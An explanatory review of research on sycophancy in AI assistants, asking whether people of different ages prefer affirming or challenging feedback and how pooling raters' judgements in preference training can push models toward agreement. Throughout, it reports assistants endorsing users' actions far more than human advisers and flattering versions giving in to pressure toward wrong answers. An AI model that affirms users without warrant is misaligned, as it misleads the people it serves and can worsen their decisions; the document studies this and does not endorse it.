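# Do people of different ages want assistants to affirm or challenge them, and does pooling their ratings skew training?

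## Affirmation, challenge and how assistants learn from ratings

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which first learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. Companies then adjust the models using people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements shape how an assistant gives feedback, including how readily it agrees with the person asking. On average, ratings somewhat favour agreement. Whether this tendency varies with age has been studied much less, but it matters for training because developers usually merge everyone's ratings.

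A man who wants to quit his job and open a candle shop might paste his plan into an assistant and ask for an opinion. He plans to sell 300 candles a month at a profit of $8 each, which comes to $2,400. He has never compared that figure with the rent, which is $3,500.

The assistant could answer that the plan is strong, that his eye for design will set the shop apart, and that he should sign the lease. This is an affirming response, which endorses the user's view, action or work. A neutral response sets out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Here the assistant might explain why some small shops do well and others close within a year, and let him decide. A challenging response questions the user's view or points out a fault, whatever its tone. The assistant could point out that the shop would lose $1,100 a month before he paid himself anything.

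Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built three assistants along these lines and gave them identical instructions on tone and format. Because language models tend to affirm by default, the researchers added a second step to remove leftover validating phrases from the neutral assistant's answers.

### Tone, agreement and warrant

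An assistant can disagree warmly or agree curtly, and how people react to its agreement depends on its warmth. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either shifted towards the person's opinion or kept a balanced view, and it was either full of compliments or matter-of-fact. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot was matter-of-fact, but when it was complimentary, agreement lowered trust and made it seem less authentic. An experimenter who makes an assistant warmer and more agreeable at the same time therefore can't tell which change people responded to.

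Friendliness and agreeableness are harder to separate in the models themselves. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Two models trained to sound colder performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. A developer who trains an assistant only to be friendlier may therefore also make it more agreeable.

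Sycophancy is affirmation that the facts or the situation do not warrant, so nobody can spot it by reading the answer alone. If the candles earned $14 each, the shop would bring in $4,200, the rent would be covered, and the same approving answer would be reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, designed an automatic grader to account for this. It first labels the user's claim (valid, refuted, contested and so on), then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags an answer only if the assistant failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

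That works for rent, but less well for much of what people bring to an assistant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of facts, evaluations or feelings. The candle man might want agreement about his sales figures, whether quitting is wise, and how hurt he is by his sister's doubts, but only the sales figures can be checked. Many experimenters avoid this problem by counting all active affirmation as sycophancy, as Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) do. Their experiments measure how much people like affirming responses, so they don't show that people like being misled.

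### From ratings to a trained assistant

A developer takes a request, such as the candle plan, and has a model write two answers. A rater reads both and picks the better one. Raters are people whose judgements are used to train or test an assistant, and they may be hired contractors or ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. The developer collects many thousands of these choices from many people and combines them into one training signal. The rater pool is everyone whose judgements go into that signal.

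People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a request and an answer and produces a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they didn't. In the next step, preference fine-tuning, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that raters or a reward model score highly. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

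The reward model's training data records which answer a rater chose but not why. A rater may have picked the affirming answer because it was better organised, but the record would be the same if he had picked it because he enjoyed the flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that even if raters reward agreement with users who happen to be right, the model could learn a general link between agreeing and scoring well.

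*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also describes a standard set-up in which the single score depends only on the request and the answer, not on who rated it. If younger and older raters disagree, the model therefore learns some blend of their preferences. The paper also shows mathematically that fine-tuning can enlarge a lean towards agreement in the reward model, though it does not create one.

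Ratings from ordinary users can enter training as a separate reward signal. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that, among other changes, added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company withdrew the update because users found it too flattering. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI gave its early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

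The best-known early evidence that raters favour agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of ratings collected by Anthropic, which makes Claude, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the probability of being picked by more than about 6%, and raters rewarded truthfulness too. The analysis included no information about the raters, so it can't show whether these preferences vary with age.

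In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that agreed with a misconception and a helpful one that corrected it. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people welcome a correction more easily when it is aimed at somebody else. Hired raters are often in the same position, judging advice meant for another person.

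Three years later, the preference for agreeable answers appears real, but it is small and varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalysed the same Anthropic collection and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gaps were often widest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone. The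 main comparisons divide the data by type of claim, how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much was at stake, but not by the rater's age.

### What counts as preferring an answer

To find out which reply the candle man prefers, researchers can ask him to rate each one, let him try different assistants and choose which to keep talking to, or ask whether he would come back or how much he trusts what he read. They can also ask him beforehand what he wants from an assistant, which measures his stated preference. His revealed preference is what he chooses or rates highly when he tries the assistants or their replies.

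Different measures of what people want from an assistant sometimes agree. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rated an affirming assistant higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to return to it than to one that told them they were in the wrong. The study compared only two assistants, so it can't show whether a middle degree of affirmation would have done better still. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave about 1,000 people answers at five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to gushing. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive level and then fell. Warmth also mostly peaked at mild support, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again for the most gushing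 answers. Which answer people preferred therefore depended on the scale and the subject. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly found that people viewed an assistant's excitement favourably but not its obsequiousness, although the scale treats both as facets of sycophancy.

What people say they want can also differ from what they rate highly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, start from an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. They then had 200 Americans discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 points lower for respect than the model with no special instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, but they exchanged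 about as many messages with it as with the others. Versions with instructions to flatter did no better than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so tone may explain part of the drop in ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 study found a similar split. In one sample, people said they valued understanding and reassurance far more from those close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from either. In another, 500 people held short conversations with the affirming, neutral and challenging assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and picked one to continue with. They picked the affirming assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the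 most useful advice. The researchers also checked whether affirmation affected some people more than others. The traits they listed included agreeableness, social ties and prior trust in AI, but not age.

Reward models are trained on people's ratings and choices, so a stated wish for honesty has no effect on them unless someone builds it into the instructions for raters. Even if a solid survey showed that older people ask for blunter feedback, it would still be unclear which responses they would choose.

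### What an age difference would look like

If older people gave lower ratings than younger people, that alone would not be evidence that they care less for affirmation. The numbers below are invented ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Raters | Affirming answer | Challenging answer | Average | Gain from affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Aged 70, if they are just stricter | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
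| Aged 70, if affirmation matters less to them | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

In both versions the 70-year-olds' ratings average a point lower, so a researcher who reported only averages could not tell the two apart. Only the last row shows an age interaction, which means that affirmation raises ratings by different amounts at different ages, rather than one age group rating everything higher.

Training from paired choices depends on the gain. A strict rater who marks both answers down by a point still picks the same one, so in the middle row the older raters would push the assistant towards affirmation about as strongly as the younger ones. In the last row, the older raters would choose almost at random. Thumbs-up data are harder to interpret because each click rates a single answer, so it also reflects how strict the rater is in general.

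Interactions are also hard to detect. With two equal age groups, the margin of error on the difference between their gains is twice that on the overall gain, so researchers need roughly four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely. A study just big enough to show that people like affirmation can easily miss a real age difference, so finding no significant effect of age in such a study is only weak evidence that the age groups are alike.

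Even if a survey from 2026 showed an interaction, it would still need explaining. People may come to need less approval as they get older. The interaction could also be a cohort effect, a difference between age groups that comes from when people were born rather than how old they are. The 70-year-olds in the survey would have been born around 1956 and the 25-year-olds around 2001. They went to different kinds of school, and the older group met chatbots at about 66, the younger at about 21. Another possible explanation is life stage, which means a person's circumstances, such as being a student, new to a job, a parent, retired or bereaved. Life stage overlaps with age but isn't the same thing.

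A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing from those of birth cohort, because everyone of a given age in it was born at about the same time. Following the same people for decades would help, but assistants of this kind only reached the general public in late 2022, and they keep changing while people age. Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so no amount of data can fully separate the effects of ageing, cohort and calendar year without an extra assumption. Life stage is easier to separate from age, because researchers can compare 45-year-olds in their first year in a trade with 45-year-olds who have twenty years in it.

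A developer acting on an age difference would need to know which of these explains it. If ageing causes the difference, feedback that suits today's 70-year-olds should also suit future 70-year-olds. If it is a cohort effect, the same feedback will gradually suit 70-year-olds less well as people born later reach that age. And if the candle man wants encouragement because he is about to give up a salary, his age is a poor guide to what he will rate highly, since he could be in that position at 27 or 66.

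## Experiments that compare affirming and challenging assistants

Researchers who compare affirming and challenging assistants seldom report whether the result depends on age, but Cheng and colleagues did. In one of their experiments, affirmation appealed less to older people than to younger ones. The difference would be large if real, but the estimate is very imprecise and was one of many they tested. No age difference was statistically significant when people discussed their own conflicts.

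### Affirmation against disapproval

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily assistants take the user's side. They gave 11 models about 3,000 ordinary requests for personal advice and compared the answers with advice from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies. Most answers neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised what the user had done, so the researchers left those out. Among the rest, the models endorsed the user's actions 87% of the time on average, and the humans 39%. The researchers also collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and other users judged the author to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of these posts.

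The researchers then used four of these quarrels in an experiment with 804 people. In one, the author tells relatives about a pregnancy at a brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Each participant read one quarrel, imagined being its author, and read one reply from an AI. The affirming reply was based on GPT-4o's own answer, which found no fault with the author. For the challenging reply, the researchers had GPT-4o argue the opposite in the same style, using the reasons Reddit users had given. They also made a chattier version of each reply, in the voice of a close friend.

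Their second experiment used conflicts from people's own lives. From 1,713 recruits, they kept 800 who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. Each person discussed their conflict for eight rounds with one of two versions of an assistant. One version had hidden instructions to regard the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and unjustified. Both had to stay polite and empathic.

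Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, with 801 people, to the version published in *Science* in March 2026. It reused the imagined quarrels and the plainly worded replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The table shows how many points affirmation added in each experiment, on scales that run up to seven. The first column is for plainly worded replies.

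| | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, author of reply varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Feeling in the right | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Averaged over both voices, affirmation raised the wish to return by 0.54 points. In the chattier voice it added only about a quarter of a point, but after correction for multiple tests, the voice made a reliable difference only to moral trust. People rated the same reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but affirmation swayed their view of the quarrel about as much whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

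The last two rows show the harms that Cheng and colleagues set out to measure. People who received affirmation felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a challenging reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Nobody sent these messages, and the researchers did not check whether people in the second experiment repaired their real relationships. The affirming assistant may have had this effect because it seldom brought up the other side. In the live chats, it asked the user to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages.

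The size of these preferences depends heavily on what the affirming assistant is compared with. The challenging assistant was told to find the user at fault whatever the user said, and for the live chats the researchers deliberately chose situations where either party might have a point, so its criticism was as unearned as the other assistant's approval. Someone who rated it poorly may have been objecting to an unfair verdict rather than missing the praise. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral comparison as a limitation, and explain that people often read neutral replies as implicitly taking their side.

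### Whether age changed the effect

In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report tests of whether age and many other traits changed the effect of affirmation. For the imagined quarrels, affirmation added 0.0234 fewer points to a person's wish to use the assistant again with each extra year of age.

Across a 40-year age gap, that comes to about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, which is more than the average gain of 0.54. The participants' mean age was 38. If the trend were a straight line, affirmation would add about 0.8 points for a 25-year-old and practically nothing for a 65-year-old. Trust in the assistant's morals followed a similar pattern, with a drop of 0.0262 points per year of age, or about one point over 40 years.

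The uncertainty is just as large. The standard error on the first figure, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, was 0.0110 per year. For a 40-year age difference, that gives a 95% interval from about −1.8 to −0.1 points. Older people would prefer the assistant that told them off if the true difference were −1.8 points, while age would hardly matter if it were −0.1.

Taken alone, both age results are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if age made no difference, and it was 0.034 for the wish to return and 0.012 for moral trust. But the researchers also tested many other traits, including personality, gender, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and how often people used it. Their published numbers imply 22 tests for each of the four ratings of the assistant, or 88 in total. Even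 if no trait mattered, four or five of those tests would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Four did, including the two for age, and the other two involved conscientiousness and agreeableness.

To deal with this, Cheng and colleagues also report q-values, calculated using the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. A final step lowers any q-value that is higher than the next one. Age had the smallest of the 22 p-values for the wish to return, so its q-value is 0.034 × 22 ÷ 1, or about 0.74. Its q-value for moral trust is 0.26.

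If a researcher accepts every result with a q-value up to 0.05, at most about 5% of those findings should be false on average. Accepting the age difference in the wish to return would require raising that limit to 74%. Among 22 tests, luck alone would often produce a result at least this strong. The 74% is not the chance that this particular age difference is false.

Correcting only for the four ratings of the assistant would be fair in a new study that named age in advance, since someone interested only in age has no reason to correct for tests of conscientiousness. In this study, that gentler correction would have left the age result for moral trust just significant, with a q-value of 0.046, but not the age result for the wish to return. It is harder to justify here because anyone who picks out age now has already seen that it was among the few traits with low p-values.

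The pattern did not reappear in the live chats. The preprint lists every interaction with a p-value below 0.05, and none of those from the live chats involves age. Age also did not significantly change the measured harms in either experiment, which were how much affirmation made people feel they were in the right and how much it discouraged them from making amends.

Neither experiment was big enough to settle whether the preference for affirmation varies with age, though. If people 40 years apart truly differed by half a point, nearly as much as the average preference itself, the first experiment would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference, even before any correction. The true difference would have had to be about 1.2 points to give the conventional 80% chance. The live experiment was almost the same size. If it was about as precise, it could have produced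 an estimate of 0.8 points over 40 years that didn't appear in the list. The samples were also fairly young, with mean ages of 38 and 36, so they probably included few people over 70.

Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference between the two experiments, but the stories may have played a part. The narrator of one is a 15-year-old who hurts her mother by calling her aunt "Mom". In another, the narrator is a parent who outshines a cousin by giving the cousin's teenage daughter a designer handbag. A 60-year-old might identify with the offended mother in either story and find it hard to trust an AI that excuses the narrator. There is weak evidence for this in the data. Older participants felt less in the right about the imagined quarrels and were more willing to make amends, but they were less willing to make amends in the live chats, where everybody was defending their own conduct.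 Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Older people were not stricter raters overall. In both experiments, the general effect of age on the four ratings was close to zero and never significant, with a difference of at most about 0.3 points between people 40 years apart in age.

The *Science* article reports that no trait significantly changed the effect of affirmation on ratings of the adviser. Its main text gives no separate age figure for the added experiment. Cheng and colleagues put the data from the first two experiments online. If the third set is also available, combining all three would cover about 2,400 people and shrink the margin of error on the age difference by roughly 40%.

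### Affirmation against neutral answers

Ibrahim and colleagues supplied the missing neutral comparison in five studies with 3,075 people in all. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming assistant or the neutral one. They rated the affirming assistant higher for understanding and care, by 0.54 standard deviations, and for recognising their strengths, by 0.73. It also left them somewhat surer of what to do next. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. People therefore found affirmation attractive even when the alternative was neutral rather than critical, but they valued it as support rather than as better information.

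The choice experiment supports the same conclusion. After trying all three assistants, 54.6% of the 500 participants picked the affirming one. The people who picked it were more likely than those who picked the challenging one to call it the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. Neither the order in which people tried the assistants nor the topic they brought made a difference.

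The other 45.4% chose an assistant that did not affirm them. The test statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that the two alternatives received about 25% and 20% of the choices. This split could reflect differences between groups, but it could equally reflect individual taste or the mood of the conversation. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants chose on a first impression.

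The longest of the five studies suggests that first impressions last. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either held 12 conversations with one of the three assistants or had no AI sessions. The conversations were about situations where the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help a friend. People with the affirming assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral or challenging one. Their sense that the AI understood them rose slightly over the weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

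By the end of the same study, people with the affirming assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people around them with an AI that made them feel almost as well understood. This explanation relies on correlations between the measures, which are weaker evidence than the random assignment behind the main result. The study also found no significant effect on how willing people were to admit that they might be wrong.

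In another study, of 1,099 people, participants had one conversation about a conflict with an assistant. Those who talked to an affirming assistant did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. Part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in the quarrel experiments therefore probably came from their challenging assistant pushing people towards apologising, and not only from the affirming one pushing them away. The two teams used different questions, so the comparison is loose.

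Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the results varied with how often people used AI and how close they were to the person they would normally confide in. None of the traits they tested changed the main results, but the article does not list age among them. This omission is unfortunate because the three-week sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, which makes it better suited to the question than Cheng and colleagues' samples.

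The data are public, so someone could still run the test if the files include participants' ages. It would be imprecise for the choice experiment, because splitting the 500 people into a younger and an older half would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference between them. If 58% of the younger half and 51% of the older half had picked the affirming assistant, the result would still be compatible with no difference. The recruiters also balanced that sample by gender but not by age, so if the taste for affirmation falls with age, a sample younger than the public would overstate the public's taste for it.

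### More affirmation than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,510 Americans to test whether people would like assistants to agree with them even more than everyday assistants do, which is already a good deal. Each person made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but also causes inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was sometimes an ordinary one and sometimes one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

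The ordinary chatbot supported the way the person was leaning in 62% of the considerations it raised. With the extra instructions, that share rose to 77%, and the chatbot also flattered people more.

On five-point scales, participants rated the more agreeable chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot in a later task, though this last difference was only marginally significant. They had a reason to answer honestly, because this choice decided which chatbot a random 1% of them would get. The differences are so small that participants were closer to indifferent than put off, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that users always want more agreement.

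The more agreeable chatbot also left the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions about as far apart as if they had decided alone, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive them further apart. The ordinary chatbot brought their decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat, and made answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. In these tasks, the harm from extra agreement was therefore that people's decisions no longer moved closer together.

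Conlon and Schwardmann's sample had a mean age of 42.7, compared with 48.2 for US adults. The differences they report between people concern AI use, and the ordinary chatbot brought decisions together more among those who used AI at least weekly. The main text has no comparison by age, although their data would suit one unusually well. Each person rated both chatbots several times, which gives about 10,000 ratings and a margin of error of only 0.03 points on the overall difference in usefulness. Comparing the older and younger halves of the sample would roughly double that margin to 0.06, so it could still detect a very small age difference, but only in how people react to going from ordinary agreement to even more of it.

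Naveed and Fain used a different task and found the same flat response to extra agreement. They ran the four versions of their assistant through standard tests before participants discussed policy. On one test, where 50% would be neutral, the version told to put accuracy first agreed with the user's stated opinion 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the most flattering one 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one on 59.6% and the most flattering one on 8.7%.

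Yet participants rated the most flattering version about the same as the ordinary one. They did not see its errors in the tests, which used other questions, so they were not knowingly choosing falsehoods. Still, a developer relying on satisfaction scores would not have known that the assistant gives in to users almost every time.

People also came away less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. That may be a good thing on a contested question, but Naveed and Fain had no correct answer to measure it against. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the emails improved by about the same amount with each. At least on this easy task, frankness brought no measurable gain to offset the lower approval seen in the discussions.

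The participants in these two studies were between 18 and 80 years old, but Naveed and Fain report no analysis by age. Such an analysis would have been very unlikely to succeed in the policy study, which had only about 50 people per version. The overall satisfaction gap was 0.64 points, and an estimate of how much that gap differed between the older and younger halves would have had a margin of error of about 0.5 points.

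### Why the results differ

People clearly prefer affirmation in some of these experiments and are indifferent to it in others. The results differ mostly because the teams compared affirmation with different things.

| Study | More affirming version | Less affirming version | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Finds the user in the right | Finds the user in the wrong | More affirming |
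| Ibrahim and colleagues | Supports the user's view | Sets out several views | More affirming, for emotional support |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary assistant | Accuracy before agreement | More affirming |
| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to flatter | Ordinary assistant | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Instructed to back the user's leaning | Ordinary assistant | Less affirming, very slightly |

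The ordinary assistant provides a common reference point for the rows. Cheng and colleagues gave the conversations from their live experiment to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, and both endorsed the user about as often as the assistant built to affirm. Their "affirming" version was therefore close to what people got from ChatGPT at the time, and their result shows that people like the usual level of agreement better than disapproval. The experiments in the last two rows start from that usual level and test stronger agreement. Across the rows, ratings rise from disapproval to ordinary agreement and then level off. Yu and Rau's five-level experiment, in which trust peaked at neutral or mildly supportive answers, fits this pattern fairly well.

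Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend in this imbalance after 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of agreement that users like best.

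The choice of comparison probably doesn't explain everything. Ibrahim and colleagues had people bring their own problems, while Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants puzzles about lotteries and savings. Someone who has just described a falling-out with her sister has more to gain from hearing that she behaved well than someone working out how much to put into a fund. People might still welcome more than the usual agreement on personal matters, where Yu and Rau also saw warmth ratings rise again for the most gushing answers. The experiments also differed in tone. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while Ibrahim and colleagues held tone constant.

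Comparisons near the ordinary level of affirmation are likely to matter most for training. A rater comparing two answers to the candle plan usually sees two attempts by the same model or similar ones, and both tend to be fairly agreeable. He rarely has to choose between approval and a flat statement that he is in the wrong. Experiments with such extreme pairs can show that a preference exists, but they probably overstate its strength in an average pair of answers. None of these teams trained a model on the ratings they collected, so this is an inference from how developers gather their data.

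The levelling off also makes an age difference harder to detect. So far the question has been whether affirmation raises ratings less among older people, but people of different ages might also differ in which level of affirmation they rate highest. Suppose 25-year-olds like mild support best and 70-year-olds like a neutral answer best, while both groups give the harshest and the most gushing answers the same low ratings. An experiment that used only those two extremes would show no age difference, and a developer would wrongly conclude that one level of affirmation suits everybody. Detecting the difference would take at least three levels of affirmation and several hundred people in each age group.

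All of these experiments recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about children or teenagers, although surveys find that many teenagers already confide in chatbots. They also leave out older people who don't use such websites. A 70-year-old who uses Prolific is probably more at ease with computers than most 70-year-olds, and may react to a chatbot more like a 40-year-old would. If so, even a large, careful experiment on Prolific would understate the difference between generations.

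## What people of different ages say they want from an assistant

Population surveys reach the teenagers and older adults missing from these experiments. They show that Americans under 30 are ten times as likely as those aged 65 and over to turn to a chatbot for emotional support. But the pollsters did not ask whether people prefer an assistant that agrees with them or one that points out their mistakes. Researchers who studied what people in 75 countries want from AI found only occasional differences by age and did not count requests for agreement or criticism separately.

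### Who asks for personal advice

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They asked chatbot users whether they ever used one "for emotional support or advice", and whether they used one for other purposes, such as medical advice. The percentages by age come from a Pew Research Center chart based on the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The rows for users show those percentages divided by the share of each age group that uses chatbots.

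| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for anything | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Emotional support, all adults | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Emotional support, chatbot users | 30% | 21% | 10% | 9% |
| Medical advice, all adults | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Medical advice, chatbot users | 41% | 41% | 40% | 48% |

Much of the tenfold gap arises because most older Americans don't use chatbots at all. Among users, the youngest adults are still about three and a half times as likely as the oldest to seek emotional support. That ratio is imprecise, because rounding alone means the true share for the oldest users could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Older users do ask some personal questions, and they seek medical advice at least as often as younger users do, perhaps because they have more medical problems.

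Gottfried and colleagues also asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, privacy for 54% and doubts about accuracy for 45%. None of the five reasons concerned how chatbots give feedback, so the fact that few older people use them isn't evidence that older people dislike being flattered.

Teenagers use chatbots for emotional support less than young adults do. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 12% of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used them this way, or about 19% of those who use chatbots. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) and its follow-up, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), covered advice on low moods among Americans aged 12 to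 21. The widest European survey, Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), covered 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, but it gives a breakdown by age only for France.

| Survey | Ages | People | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, US, early 2025 | 12–21 | 1,058 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13% |
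| McClain and colleagues, US, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | 1,458 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, US, November 2025 | 12–21 | 1,009 | Mental health advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Ipsos bva, France, January 2026 | 11–25 | 1,000 | Personal matters, such as stress, sadness or conflicts | 48% |

Differences in wording probably explain part of the fourfold gap between how often young French people and young Americans say they confide in AI. Ipsos bva asked about several everyday situations, including quarrels and trouble with family or friends, and more people say yes to a broader question. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) also cites a survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support", 1.5 times the share who said yes to McClain and colleagues' question.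 Use is also growing quickly, so a survey of teenagers from early 2025 isn't directly comparable with a survey of adults from 2026.

It is safer to compare ages within a single survey, and in each survey personal use rises through adolescence. In the November 2025 survey, 10% of respondents aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 24% of those aged 18 to 21. In France, personal use was 35% among those aged 11 and 12 and 61% among those aged 23 to 25. Together with the figures for American adults, these results suggest that use for emotional support peaks in the twenties.

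### Why young people use it more

Ipsos bva asked young people how easy they found it to talk about their problems with various listeners, including AI. Their answers varied with age for other people but hardly at all for AI.

| Easy to talk to about problems (France) | 11–12 | 15–16 | 19–20 | 23–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 85% | 74% | 48% | 42% |
| Friends | 81% | 79% | 65% | 57% |
| AI tools | 49% | 52% | 52% | 51% |

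Each age group probably contains fewer than 200 people, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall for parents is far too large to be chance. As teenagers become adults, they find other people harder to confide in, while AI does not seem to become easier. That could increase their personal use of AI even if the kind of answers they want stayed the same.

Young adults may also have more to confide. On a standard anxiety questionnaire, 13% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds scored high enough for a suspected anxiety disorder, compared with 45% of those aged 23 to 25. Across all ages, 68% of high scorers used AI for personal matters, and the published totals imply about 40% for everyone else. If that difference held at every age, higher anxiety would account for about 9 of the 26 percentage points by which personal use rose between the youngest and oldest groups, or about a third.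 That estimate could be too high, because anxiety and personal use are both more common among older respondents, which accounts for some of the link between them.

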